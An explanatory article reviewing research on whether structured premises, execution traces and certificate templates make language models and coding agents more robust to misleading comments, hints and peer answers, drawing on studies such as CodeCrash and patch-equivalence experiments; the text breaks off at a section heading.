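# Do explicit premises and step-by-step derivations make AI models harder to mislead?

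## What is asked of the model, and how robustness is measured

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. The text a person supplies is called the prompt. If the prompt is a bare question, the model may answer at once. If the prompt asks for reasoning first, the model writes intermediate text and then an answer that depends on it. Reasoning with no required structure is called chain-of-thought. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) traces the method to 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues showed that intermediate steps improve mathematical problem solving. The method has since become ordinary practice, and reasoning models now produce long chains of thought without being asked.

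Chain-of-thought rearranges information the model already has, whereas an agent can gather more. An agent is a model that uses tools over several steps, for example by opening a file, reading it, and deciding what to open next. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model, which proposes actions, and the harness, the ordinary deterministic code that carries them out or refuses them.

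Some prompts require more than free-form reasoning: the model must list its premises (the statements it takes as given), trace the relevant steps, and derive a conclusion from what it has written. For a program, the model writes an execution trace, an account of what the program does on a given input, by reading the code without running it. Ugare and Chandra combine these requirements in a certificate template, a form that the model must fill in before it answers. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar, earlier format, in which the model numbers its premises and cites the relevant numbers at each step.

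A misleading input is any material that points to a wrong answer, such as a false comment in a program, a false claim inside a question, or a wrong answer from another model. Whether a list of premises protects a model against such input depends on where the premises come from.

### A valid derivation from a false comment

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. Because validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, a valid argument can have a false premise and a false conclusion.

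Take a small Python function:

```python
def largest(xs):
    # xs is sorted
    return xs[-1]
```

The expression `xs[-1]` means the last element of the list. What does the function return for the list [3, 9, 4]? A model that takes the comment at its word might fill in its form like this:

1. The list is in ascending order (from the comment).
2. The function returns the last element (from the code).
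3. The last element of an ascending list is its largest.
4. The largest element of [3, 9, 4] is 9.
5. Therefore the function returns 9.

The conclusion follows from the lines above it, but it is wrong because line 1 is false. A model that compares line 1 with the input finds that 9 comes before 4, drops the premise, reads off the last element and answers 4. This comparison is an example of grounding, which means checking a premise against evidence other than the statement it came from. Both models stated premises and derived a conclusion, so the format alone does not distinguish them. The example is easy because the list that contradicts the comment is in the same prompt. In a large codebase, the contradicting line may be in another file, and only an agent that opens that file will find it.

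If the input is [4, 3, 9] instead, the comment is still false and the same derivation still relies on it, but the answer, 9, happens to be right. A grader who checks only final answers will give it full credit. Ling and colleagues show a real example from school mathematics, a question about how much more likely a result of one die roll is than a result of two rolls. The model wrongly calculated both probabilities, as 1/3 and 1/12, but their difference is 25 percentage points, which is the correct answer.

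The example in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) is almost a professional version of `largest`. A C function evicts an entry from a cache, and a stale comment suggests that a helper function removes the entry, when the helper only removes the entry's key from an index. Further down, the code releases the entry's memory and then reads from it, a security flaw known as use-after-free. The model correctly reported a use-after-free but blamed the helper because of the comment. An engineer who relied on that explanation to patch the program would change the wrong line. A second model, set to judge the explanation, was misled by the same comment.

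### Reasons for and against writing premises down

Ugare and Chandra argue that a prompt template that structures the agent's reasoning, and not only the layout of its answer, makes the agent gather evidence before it concludes. A field for what a function does, and at which line, is hard to fill in properly without opening the function. Without the template, a model can guess from the function's name.

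Writing premises down also exposes assumptions. Hu and colleagues found explanations that relied on a supposed Linux kernel convention, or on the behaviour of code the model had never received. Such a claim is easy to overlook in flowing prose, but if it has its own field, a reader or a program can pick it out and request its source. Short, separate steps are also easier to check. Ling and colleagues had a model check reasoning one step at a time, showing it only the premises that each step cited, and it found far more faults than when it judged a whole chain at once. They suspect that irrelevant premises had been distracting it.

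However, explicit premises have the problem seen in the `largest` example, where the false input goes straight into the premise list. It may then look more credible than it did as a comment, because a numbered premise reads like an established fact. In the cache example, Hu and colleagues had the model fill in a structured record, and the record repeated the error. It listed the helper as an operation that frees the entry and placed the flaw on the next line. The structure did not keep the model from accepting the comment, but it did put the false claim in a field where a separate audit could compare it with the code and reject it. An experiment showing that structure makes errors easier to catch does not show that it makes the model harder to mislead.

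Asking for citations helps only to a limited extent. The harness of He and colleagues gives each entry in a certificate one of four grades: open (nothing there yet), filled (prose without a recognized source), cited (a reference to a file and line that exists) or witnessed (an observation that the harness itself obtained by running something). They note that a cited entry may still misread its source. The premise "xs is sorted, line 2" would be graded as cited, because line 2 does contain that comment.

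A false premise can also pass from one agent to another. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) recounts a digital forensics test in which an examiner's interpretation of file timestamps rested on an unsupported claim about Windows 10's default settings. Most of the models confirmed the interpretation, although they had the knowledge to object. Becker and colleagues worry that agents may approve one another's conclusions without checking the reasons, so that the next agent receives an unsupported premise as verified evidence.

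Agents can also fail in two other ways despite making an effort. *CodeTracer* (2026), an analysis of thousands of coding-agent runs, found that agents frequently gather the right diagnostic evidence and then fail to act on it. Agents can also investigate thoroughly but stop one step too soon. In an example from Ugare and Chandra, an agent was asked whether a check in a program was necessary. It traced five functions and found a case that seemed to require the check, but missed that code further on already handled that case. Its answer was wrong, even though it appeared to have a lot of support.

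### Accuracy, loss and robustness gain

Measuring whether a model is hard to mislead requires at least two test sets, one with clean inputs and one with the same inputs plus something misleading. Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, build such pairs for code. They remove each program's comments to get a plain baseline, then insert false comments, false printed messages or false hints. None of these changes the program's result, so any fall in accuracy comes from the added text. They report the fall both in percentage points and as a share of the baseline accuracy.

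The comparison of interest needs four numbers, because each of two prompts has a clean score and a misled score. Loss is the clean score minus the misled score. The difference between the two losses has no settled name, so call it the robustness gain:

robustness gain = (loss with chain-of-thought) − (loss with the structured prompt)

The figures below are invented, to show how the measure behaves.

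| Prompt (invented figures) | Clean inputs | Misleading inputs | Loss | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 80% | 60% | 20 points | (baseline) |
| Structured, case A | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0 points |
| Structured, case B | 82% | 76% | 6 points | 14 points |
| Structured, case C | 62% | 60% | 2 points | 18 points |

In case A, the structured prompt raises accuracy by ten points on both clean and misleading inputs. It is the better choice for anyone who only wants more right answers, but it is no more robust, because misleading text lowers accuracy by as much as before. Case B shows what the results of a protective prompt would look like. Case C has the largest robustness gain but is the worst prompt in the table. It does no better than chain-of-thought on misleading inputs and much worse on clean ones, so its accuracy drops little when misleading text is added because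 it was already low. A robustness gain therefore means little without the clean and misleading scores used to calculate it.

The choice between absolute and relative loss also matters. In case A, the loss stays at 20 points, but the relative loss falls from 25% (20 of 80) to about 22% (20 of 90), which could be mistaken for a small improvement in robustness. Robustness gain here is always measured in points.

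### Catching falsehoods and raising false alarms

The catch rate is the share of false inputs that a model identifies as false. Accuracy does not show whether the model noticed the problem. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures the catch rate on mathematics problems in three versions: one correct, one with a flaw in its premises, and one with the flaw plus an instruction to look for errors. It compares how often a model reports the flaw unprompted with how often it does so when told to check. The gap between the two rates distinguishes models that cannot detect the flaw from models that can but do not check unless told to.

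A model that calls every input false catches all the false ones, so a catch rate should be read alongside the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct inputs, or correct pieces of work, that the model rejects. Li and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate. Ling and colleagues give the figures for both, although their model judged chains of reasoning rather than inputs. When GPT-3.5-turbo checked whole chains at once, it caught 7% of the faulty ones and rejected 3% of the valid ones. With numbered premises and step-by-step checking, it caught 54% and rejected 15%.

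Whether that tradeoff is good depends on how common errors are. If 50 of every 1,000 items are faulty, a checker with the second pair of rates would flag 27 of them along with about 142 sound items, so only one flag in six would be correct. If half the items were faulty, nearly four flags in five would be correct.

Catch rate can also be higher or lower than accuracy, because a model may flag a comment as possibly wrong and then follow it anyway, or ignore the comment without flagging it and answer correctly.

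Two more measures are needed when the misleading material comes from other models. Conformity is a model's change of answer towards what its peers say, and changing an answer is often right. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) therefore counts harmful revisions, where a right answer becomes wrong, separately from beneficial ones, where a wrong answer becomes right. A model that rarely changes its answer has few of either. Qu and colleagues point out that the two rates are not strictly comparable, because harmful revisions come from questions the model initially got right and beneficial ones from questions it got wrong, which are probably harder.

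### What each kind of study can show

The evidence comes from six kinds of study, each with limitations. Prompt comparisons give the same model the same tasks under two prompts and can show that structure raises accuracy. Ugare and Chandra's comparison, however, plants no errors and scores only the final answer, so it measures neither the gain in robustness nor whether the premises were true. Experiments with planted falsehoods measure loss or catch rate directly, though the errors are artificial, and the results bear on structured prompts only if the experiment tests one; Lam and colleagues compare direct answers with chain-of-thought. Audits of written reasoning, such as that of Hu and colleagues, can establish that a premise is false, but not that it led the model to its answer. Studies of acting agents come closest to real use, but many features of a run vary together. For instance, *Enforcing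 Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) found that runs containing reasoning about code resolved more software issues (p = 0.021 for one agent and 0.048 for another), but this association does not show that the reasoning was the cause. In studies with scripted peers, the experimenter writes the answers that one model sees and so controls exactly how many peers are wrong, but the peers in Qu and colleagues' study give no reasons and cannot reply. Live groups of agents do exchange reasons, but their results need a suitable baseline. If one of three agents has read a false passage, the other two can outvote it without any discussion, so Becker and colleagues compare each debate with a vote among three separate samples of the same model, with the same number having read the passage.

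## Prompt comparisons on code without planted errors

Ugare and Chandra of Meta published their test of the certificate template in March 2026. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same coding tasks under two prompts. Under the standard prompt, the models had to answer and explain their answer in ordinary language, which is a form of chain-of-thought. The other prompt contained the template. In most runs the model worked as an agent that could open and search any file in the project's repository but could not run the code.

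Real code can mislead a reader even without planted errors. A function's name may suggest the wrong behaviour, and two changes that look alike may have different effects. The comparison is therefore relevant to robustness, but it cannot measure a gain because no errors were planted.

### The template for comparing two patches

A patch is a proposed change to a program, usually a bug fix. The agent is given two patches for the same bug and must decide whether they are equivalent. If one patch is known to fix the bug, an agent that recognises equivalence can grade the other without anyone setting up a machine to run the project's tests. This is useful because developers who train coding models need very large numbers of such grades.

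The template begins by defining two patches as equivalent if the project's existing tests give the same pass or fail results for both. The relevant tests are those that failed before the fix and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass. A difference in behaviour that no test exercises does not count.

The agent then writes the premises. These list which files each patch changes and how, and what behaviour each group of tests checks. The agent can copy the details of the changes from the patches, but it has to read the tests to find out what they check.

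The longest part is the analysis. For each test that the fix should turn from failing to passing, the agent states whether the test will pass or fail with each patch, supports each claim with an execution trace, and marks the two outcomes as the same or different. It covers tests that already passed only if it judges that the patches could affect them differently. A further field covers edge cases, but only those that the actual tests exercise.

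To answer "not equivalent", the agent must then name a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other, and explain why. To answer "equivalent", it must state that no such test exists and give a reason. One test is enough to show that the patches differ, but showing that they are equivalent requires covering every test, and the template accepts a single line of explanation for that. In the last fields, the agent applies the definition of equivalence to the predicted outcomes and answers yes or no.

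No program checks the entries in the completed form, so the agent can fill a field with a wrong trace as easily as a right one. Ugare and Chandra's reason for calling the form a certificate, that the agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", is therefore too strong. Machine checking is possible on a small scale. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) used it on 20 equivalence questions and caught six of eight wrong judgments.

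### A function called `format`

One example comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Two patches try to fix a bug in how Django prints years before 1000 as two digits. The first computes `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`, which appears to pad the year to four digits and keep the last two. The second computes `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`, which takes the remainder after dividing by 100 and pads it to two digits. With the standard prompt, the agent tried the year 476. It got "0476" and then "76" from the first patch and "76" from the second, and concluded that the patches were equivalent.

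That calculation is correct for Python's built-in `format` function, but the file being patched defines its own `format` at line 340. Python looks for a name in the current function, then in the file, and then among its built-in functions, so the patch calls Django's version. That version takes a date and treats the d in "04d" as the day of the month. The number 476 has no day, so the code raises an error and the test fails. With the template, the agent opened the definition, followed these steps and named the test that separates the patches.

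The standard answer was a valid derivation from a false premise, which the agent had assumed from the function's name. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is common. A model rarely sees a whole program, so it fills the gaps with assumptions, some of them based on names. In one of the paper's examples, a C function saves a field `a` of a structure in a variable, sets the whole structure to zero, and returns the first element of what it saved. The function returns zero if `a` is an array stored inside the structure, but it could return anything if `a` is a pointer to memory elsewhere, because that memory isn't cleared. The prompt doesn't include the definition that would settle which case applies. In the Django case, the definition was in the repository, where the agent could have looked it up.

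The example shows less clearly which instruction led the agent to check the method definitions. The agent found the second `format` in a step headed "method definitions", but the published patch template has no such field and requires only a trace through the code. Either the agent added the step itself or it was using a different version of the template.

### The templates for bugs and for questions

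In fault localization, the agent has to find the lines of code that make a test fail. It receives the test and the repository, but no error message. The template has four phases. The agent first describes, in numbered premises, what the test does and what result it requires. It then follows the calls from the test into the program, noting where each important method is and what it does. Next, it claims that the code at a particular line contradicts a particular premise. Finally, it ranks its predictions, citing a claim for each. Before opening a file, the agent must also write down what it expects to find there, and after reading the file, whether the expectation was correct.

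A bug in Mockito, a Java testing library, shows the intended effect. The program crashed because a method kept calling itself. With the standard prompt, the agent blamed that method and its callers, and stopped after one turn. With the template, it traced the crash back to an earlier method that replaces a safe table entry with one that points to itself, which makes the later method call itself endlessly. Its top prediction covered the line that the real fix changed. However, the agent worded one premise as a guess about what the test "would call", so a filled premise field does not prove that the agent looked anything up.

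The template for questions about code has a table listing each function the agent examined, its location and its behaviour. The behaviour column is marked "verified", but the agent does the verifying itself, so the label isn't independent confirmation. In other fields, the agent records where each important variable is created, changed and used, and cites a file and line as evidence for each property it relies on. For the last field, the agent describes what evidence would exist if the opposite answer were true, and searches for it.

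The questions come from *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026), which Chandra also worked on. It has 15 questions based on code review comments from GitHub, five each for Java, Python and C++, and each question has a detailed marking scheme. One question is whether it matters which of two ways a C++ program uses to look up a table entry. An answer loses points for treating a missing key as possible, because in this program a key can never be missing. With the standard prompt, the agent made that mistake and scored 79%. With the template, it traced where the program fills the table and where it sets the key, found the same four values in both places, and scored 100%.

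### How much accuracy rose

Ugare and Chandra tested patch comparison on two sets from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software issues with tests. The curated set has 170 pairs of patches that different agents wrote for the same bug, chosen to be hard. The other has 200 patches from one agent, half of them correct, each paired with the known good fix. For fault localization, they drew 100 bugs at random from Defects4J, a database of real Java bugs, and could evaluate 90 of them. A bug counts as solved only if the agent's first five predictions cover every region that the real fix changed.

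The table converts the published percentages into numbers of items. The last column gives a rough 95% interval for the difference in points, calculated as if each prompt had its own sample of n items, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies:

difference ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

| Task and sample | Model | Standard | Template | Change in items | Rough 95% interval, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
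| Curated patch pairs (170) | Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% | +18 | +3 to +18 |
| Agent-written patches (200) | Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% | +12 | 0 to +12 |
| Agent-written patches (200) | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% | +14 | +1 to +13 |
| Bugs located, top five (90) | Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% | +4 | −10 to +19 |
| Bugs located, top five (90) | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% | −1 | −15 to +12 |
| Code questions (15) | Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% | about +1.3 | (too few) |
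| Code questions (15) | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% | about +0.1 | (too few) |

The patch results are the strongest. On the curated pairs, the template cut errors from 37 to 19. On the agent-written patches, both models improved by a similar amount, although the intervals only just exclude zero. The formula probably makes these intervals too wide, because both prompts were tested on the same items and probably led to errors on many of the same ones. For comparison, a simple measure of text similarity reaches 73% on these 200 patches when its cut-off is chosen to suit them.

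The fault localization results are much less certain. Opus located 43 bugs with the template and 39 without it. Counting the bugs that only one of the two prompts located would be a better test than the interval in the table, but a net gain of four would still be too small to rule out chance. Even if the template gained four bugs and lost none, a split that one-sided in either direction would arise by chance one time in eight. Sonnet did slightly worse with the template on every measure. It located 27 bugs with the template and 28 without it within its first five predictions, 23 and 27 within its first three, and 15 and 18 (16.7% and 20.0%) with its first prediction alone.

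The gains looked larger in an earlier test on 50 bugs whose relevant files were short enough to fit into one prompt. Opus working as an agent improved from 26 to 31 of the 43 bugs that could be scored (60.5% to 72.1%). The five-point gain in the abstract is the smaller gain from the larger sample, rounded up.

The code questions are weak evidence. A gain of 8.7 points on 15 questions is equivalent to 1.3 perfect answers, and the lookup question alone, which rose from 79% to 100%, contributes 1.4 of those points. Mohammed and colleagues tried 20 models on the same questions, and the three best were not significantly better than the next nine. The two models that graded the answers, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, agreed 85% of the time, but they could share a bias towards answers full of citations. Sonnet's standard score is also given as 84.2% in the results table and 85.3% in the text beside it.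 If the second figure is right, Sonnet's small gain becomes a small loss.

The template helped both models compare patches, but its effect on the other two tasks is uncertain and may depend on the model. Ugare and Chandra conclude more broadly that it consistently improves accuracy on all three tasks, and the abstract of their June 2026 workshop talk repeats the claim. Every headline figure rose for Opus, but only the patch result clearly rose for Sonnet. Ugare and Chandra suggest that the benefit may level off when a model is already strong. That would fit Sonnet's high score on the questions, but not its result on the bugs, where it started 12 points below Opus and still gained nothing.

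### Fewer false alarms, hardly more catches

The curated set also shows which pairs benefited. Ugare and Chandra chose its non-equivalent pairs because the patches looked alike but only one fixed the bug. In its equivalent pairs, both patches passed all the tests. The published rates imply 70 non-equivalent and 100 equivalent pairs.

| Curated pairs | Standard | Template | Change in pairs | Rough 95% interval, points |
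|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look alike but differ (70) | 55 right (78.6%) | 58 right (82.9%) | +3 | −9 to +17 |
| Equivalent (100) | 78 right (78.0%) | 93 right (93.0%) | +15 | +5 to +25 |

Fifteen of the 18 additional right answers are on equivalent pairs, where the template cut false alarms from 22 to 7. It caught only three more of the pairs whose appearance was misleading. The Django patches are that kind of pair, so the best-known example of the template's use comes from the group where it helped least. The sample is too small to show that the two gains differ (the interval for the gap between them runs from −5 to +27 points), but it provides no evidence that the template protects especially well against misleading appearances.

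The template's design may explain the pattern. With the standard prompt, an agent can call two patches different just because they are written differently. With the template, it has to name a test that would tell them apart, or answer "equivalent" if it can't find one. That rule should reduce false alarms, but it doesn't help an agent that has overlooked a real difference.

The gain might also come from the definition at the top of the template. Patches that pass the same tests often behave differently. In *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to compare 331 agent-written patches that had passed their tests with the reference fixes. The system flagged 109 as behaving differently, and running the code confirmed 94 of them, or 28% of the 331. An agent that takes "equivalent" in its everyday sense would be right to call such a pair different,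 but the curated test would mark that answer wrong. Ugare and Chandra describe the standard prompt as a minimal prompt asking whether the patches are equivalent. Unless it also contained their definition, some of the 15 additional right answers may reflect a clearer question rather than better reasoning.

The same finding means that the 93% accuracy measures only how often the agent correctly predicts test results. That is the right target if a training pipeline would otherwise have used those tests for grading. A reviewer who wants to know whether a patch does what the reference fix does needs a stricter measure.

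### Structure or effort

Agents with the template also took more steps. On the curated pairs, the average rose 2.8-fold, from 10 to 28. On the agent-written patches, it roughly doubled for both models. On the code questions, it rose by a factor of 1.8 for Opus and 1.4 for Sonnet, whose accuracy there barely changed. An agent that opens more files has more chances to find a second `format`, whether or not a template prompted it to open them.

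Ugare and Chandra did not run a control with the same effort and no template, which would be needed to separate the two explanations. Such a control could run the standard prompt three times on each pair and take the majority answer, which would take about 30 steps. At 78.2% accuracy per run, the vote could reach at most about 88%, and only if every pair were equally hard for the model. Real pairs differ in difficulty, so the vote would score lower, but the ceiling is so close to the template's 88.8% that only an experiment could settle the question.

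Their results include some evidence that effort is not the whole explanation. Opus scored 87.5% when it judged the 200 agent-written patches in a single call, with the changed files included in the prompt, and 87.0% when it explored the repository for about 20 steps under the standard prompt. Those steps did not raise the score, whereas the template's 38 steps came with a gain of six points. In the smaller set of bugs, some runs put all the code into one prompt, so the number of steps could not vary. The template still raised the top-five score in those runs, from 55.6% to 63.9%. The percentages fit a sample of 36 bugs, which makes the gain three bugs.

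*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) examined reasoning models that write and repair Python code. Reasoning did not consistently help, and where it did, longer reasoning did not help more. Cutting the stored reasoning in half caused no significant loss of accuracy in the comparisons it evaluated. This is evidence against the idea that length alone explains the template's gains, although an agent's steps also bring in new files, which longer reasoning alone does not.

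*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer to providing the missing control. After an agent wrote a patch, a second pass reviewed it, either with a set of procedures for inspecting assumptions and execution paths or as an ordinary review. Both reviews started from the same patch and messages. Of 44 tasks, 33 were solved before review, 33 after the structured review and 32 after the ordinary review, so the structure added at most one task over an ordinary second look. On the full set of 500 tasks, which had no ordinary review for comparison, the structured review raised the number solved from 407 to 413, gaining eight tasks and losing two. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine. The procedures differ from the certificate template, and reviewing a finished patch differs from comparing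 two.

It is also unclear which part of the template produces the gain. The patch template combines a definition of the task, premises, traces, a required counterexample and a formal conclusion. Ugare and Chandra tested these only together, and report no results from removing one field at a time, either in the main results or in the appendices. The instruction to trace each test might account for the whole gain, with the premises and the derivation adding nothing. An experiment that kept the traces and dropped the numbered premises would be easy to run and would test this directly.

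No study published up to early October 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison, either on newer models or with an independent team. The nearest work uses different methods. The system of Kachroo and colleagues shows each of two model instances only one of the two programs and has it predict that program's behaviour on a given input. Fixed rules then compare the predictions, and "unclear" is an allowed verdict. They say that a single judge that sees both programs tends to assume they agree and to adjust both explanations to match. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) similarly hides the finished patch while rebuilding the chain of reasoning from the reported issue to the intended repair, so that the patch cannot be used to justify the reasoning after the fact. The certificate template, by contrast, has one agent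 trace both patches with both in view.

### The errors that remain

With the template, Opus still got 19 curated pairs wrong, and the counts above imply that it wrongly called 12 of them equivalent. Ugare and Chandra trace such errors to code paths the agent did not follow and test assertions it missed. These errors occur in the template's weakest field, where the agent declares that no counterexample exists.

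On the 200 agent-written patches, Opus made 14 errors with the template, and Ugare and Chandra found three main causes. Sometimes the agent assumed what a function did without tracing it, despite the instructions. Sometimes the function belonged to an outside library whose source code was unavailable, and the agent guessed from the name. Guessing from a name also caused the Django error, and a template cannot prevent it when there is no source code to read. In other cases the agent found a real difference between the patches but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. The template's definition of equivalence may contribute to these errors, because it gives the agent a plausible reason to ignore a difference.

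The remaining failures in fault localization have more to do with searching for the bug. Some bugs are in a class that the test does not call directly. In one case, the test calls a parser, but the fault is in a separate configuration class, which the model consistently overlooked. Other bugs are spread over several files or require specialist knowledge, such as numerical analysis. In five of the 90 cases, the real fix changed more than five regions, so no set of five predictions could have counted as correct.

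The most troubling error is the one described earlier, in which the agent traced five functions in ClusterFuzz, a Google tool for finding software bugs, and then defended an unnecessary check for an empty build directory. The agent reported high confidence and scored 57%. Ugare and Chandra take this as a sign that deeper reasoning can lead to more confident wrong answers, though one case is not enough to tell how often that happens. The template has a field for this situation. If the check were unnecessary, some later code would have to catch the empty directory, and searching for that code would have led the agent to the right answer.

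## Experiments that plant false statements in code

The misleading names in Ugare and Chandra's repositories got there by accident, as when Django's programmers defined their own `format`. In CodeCrash, Lam and colleagues mislead the models on purpose. They took 1,279 questions about short Python programs from two existing benchmarks. CRUXEval supplied 800, about functions written by a language model and all given the uninformative name `f`. LiveCodeBench supplied 479, based on 85 human solutions to programming puzzles. These programs are more complex, and their functions have meaningful names.

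In the main task, the model reads a function and an input and predicts the output without running the code. Running the function gives the correct output, so no grader has to judge the answer. Lam and colleagues tested 17 non-reasoning models and three reasoning models. The non-reasoning models ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. All 20 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the size of the accuracy losses may not carry over to current models.

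### What CodeCrash adds to a program

The function below comes from a LiveCodeBench question, with some variables renamed. Its comment is modeled on one that Lam and colleagues gave GPT-4o as an example of a good misleading comment.

```python
def minimumCost(bits):
    ans = 0  # The ans variable is initialized but never populated.
    for pos in range(1, len(bits)):
        if bits[pos] != bits[pos - 1]:
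            ans += min(pos, len(bits) - pos)
    return ans
```

The function compares each character with the one before it and adds a cost wherever the two differ. In "0011", only the character at position 2 differs from the one before it, and the cost there is 2, so the function returns 2. If the comment were true, it would return 0.

GPT-4o wrote the false comments, and Lam and colleagues kept those that were generic and plainly contradicted the code. They placed these comments beside eight kinds of code element, including loops, conditions and return statements. In a second set of programs, the false messages are in print statements. Python executes these, unlike comments, but they don't change what the function returns. A third set contains plausible but wrong hints about the result. For `minimumCost`, such a hint might be a comment giving the answer as 4.

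The last set is a useful comparison because its code is harder to read but contains no false statements. Lam and colleagues renamed the variables to labels such as `Var_1`, rewrote conditions in roundabout ways and inserted code that never affects the result. They ran the altered programs in every set to confirm that the code still worked correctly.

### Direct answers and chain-of-thought

Each of the 17 models answered the questions directly and then with chain-of-thought. In the final version of the paper, Lam and colleagues report that the changes made the models lose on average 23.2% of their clean accuracy with direct answers and 13.8% with chain-of-thought. An earlier version gives results for each model and each kind of change, and the average losses work out at 23.0% and 13.8%. The table below converts those results into accuracy and points lost, averaged over the 17 models. Losses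 and gains were calculated before rounding.

| Change to the program | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, chain-of-thought | Loss, direct | Loss, chain-of-thought | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 77.6% | | | |
| Restructured code | 43.4% | 66.9% | 14.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| False comments | 44.0% | 66.5% | 13.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| False print statements | 44.2% | 63.0% | 13.3 | 14.6 | −1.3 |
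| Plausible wrong hints | 46.3% | 73.0% | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.5 |

The published percentages suggest that chain-of-thought removes about two fifths of the damage, but they are relative to clean accuracy, which chain-of-thought raises by 20 points. Measured in points, the average loss falls by only about a fifth, from 13.0 to 10.2. As in case A of the invented table earlier, there are many more right answers but the loss shrinks little. Accuracy is still higher with chain-of-thought for every kind of change. Even with false print statements, where the loss grows, average accuracy is 63% with chain-of-thought and 44% without it.

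Chain-of-thought helps most against wrong hints. A hint supplies a finished answer, which a model can copy if it answers at once, but a model that works through the function gets its own answer to compare with the hint. A false comment about a loop or a variable works more like a false premise, because it misdescribes one of the steps, and a model working step by step encounters every such comment. This explanation is a guess from the pattern of losses, but it fits what Lam and colleagues saw with print statements, where the models often took the messages into their reasoning as they worked through the code. Ten of the 17 models lost more points to false print statements with chain-of-thought than without it. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the loss rose from 17 to 32 points.

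This suggests a risk in prompts that require an execution trace. A line-by-line trace has to include each print statement, because the program executes it. The model could correctly note that the message has no effect on the result, or it could carelessly copy the message into the trace as a fact about the program.

The effect of chain-of-thought also varied widely between models. With false comments, it cut GPT-4o's loss from 13.3 points to 4.6, but Llama 3.1 70B's loss grew from 11.4 to 16.1. Stronger models generally gained more. The test setups also differed, since models answering directly saw two worked examples and answered three times, while models using chain-of-thought saw one example and answered once. Small differences for a single model may therefore be noise.

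Lam and colleagues also told three of the models to ignore comments and anything else that was not code. The table shows the models' accuracy on the LiveCodeBench questions with chain-of-thought.

| Model | Clean | False comments | False comments, told to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.1% | 70.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 85.4% | 86.0% |

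DeepSeek-V3 recovered a little over half of what it had lost, and the other two models recovered less. When the models answered directly, none gained more than about two points. Labeling a statement "from a comment" in a premise list is a weaker warning than the instruction to ignore comments, so it is unlikely to stop a model that follows comments despite that instruction.

In a second task, the models had to find an input that would produce a given output. False comments and print statements did not lower their accuracy on average. Many different inputs can give the same output, and Lam and colleagues found that the false text sometimes gave the models a shortcut to one that worked. Wrong hints still misled the models, which lost 20.0% of their clean accuracy with direct answers and 11.6% with chain-of-thought.

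### A comment that the reasoning never mentions

A model's reasoning can show that a false comment influenced it. Lam and colleagues describe a case in which the planted text distracted Qwen2.5-72B partway through its reasoning, and the model then argued its way to the wrong hint. A reader can find the false statement in that reasoning and check it against the code.

Another of their cases is harder to detect. GPT-4o traced a function correctly and then adopted a false comment that its written reasoning never mentions. An invented run on `minimumCost` shows what such an answer could look like:

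1. At position 1, "0" and "0" are the same, so `ans` stays at 0.
2. At position 2, "0" and "1" differ, so `ans` becomes 2.
3. At position 3, "1" and "1" are the same, so `ans` stays at 2.
4. The function returns 0.

The first three lines are true. The fourth agrees with the comment, but the text doesn't show where it came from. A reader who checked each premise against the code would approve them all and miss any influence the comment had, because the model did not list the false statement as a premise.

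The mistake can still be caught, because line 4 doesn't follow from line 3. A template that makes the model derive its conclusion from the trace might prevent this error, or at least make it obvious. That benefit would come from checking the derivation, not from listing the premises.

Even that check fails if the comment has already affected the trace. If line 2 said that the characters differ but that `ans` stays at 0, lines 3 and 4 could follow from it, and the wrong answer would look like an ordinary slip. Running the function would reveal the error but not that the comment had caused it. To establish the cause, an experimenter has to give the model the same program with and without the comment, as CodeCrash does. In ordinary use, people have only one version of the program and don't know which comment to remove.

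One test in CodeCrash suggests that models seldom examine false comments in writing, though the paper does not measure how often they follow a comment without mentioning it. Lam and colleagues gradually increased the share of eligible places in the CRUXEval programs that carried a false comment, from none to all of them. Accuracy fell, but Qwen2.5-72B's chain-of-thought became slightly shorter, from 295 to 275 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). If the model had been checking each comment against the code, its reasoning should have grown longer. Lam and colleagues conclude that it did not analyse the comments and sometimes stopped before it had analysed the code properly. The reasoning model QwQ-32B, by contrast, wrote more as the comments increased, from 1,391 to 1,814 tokens.

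### Reasoning models and plausible hints

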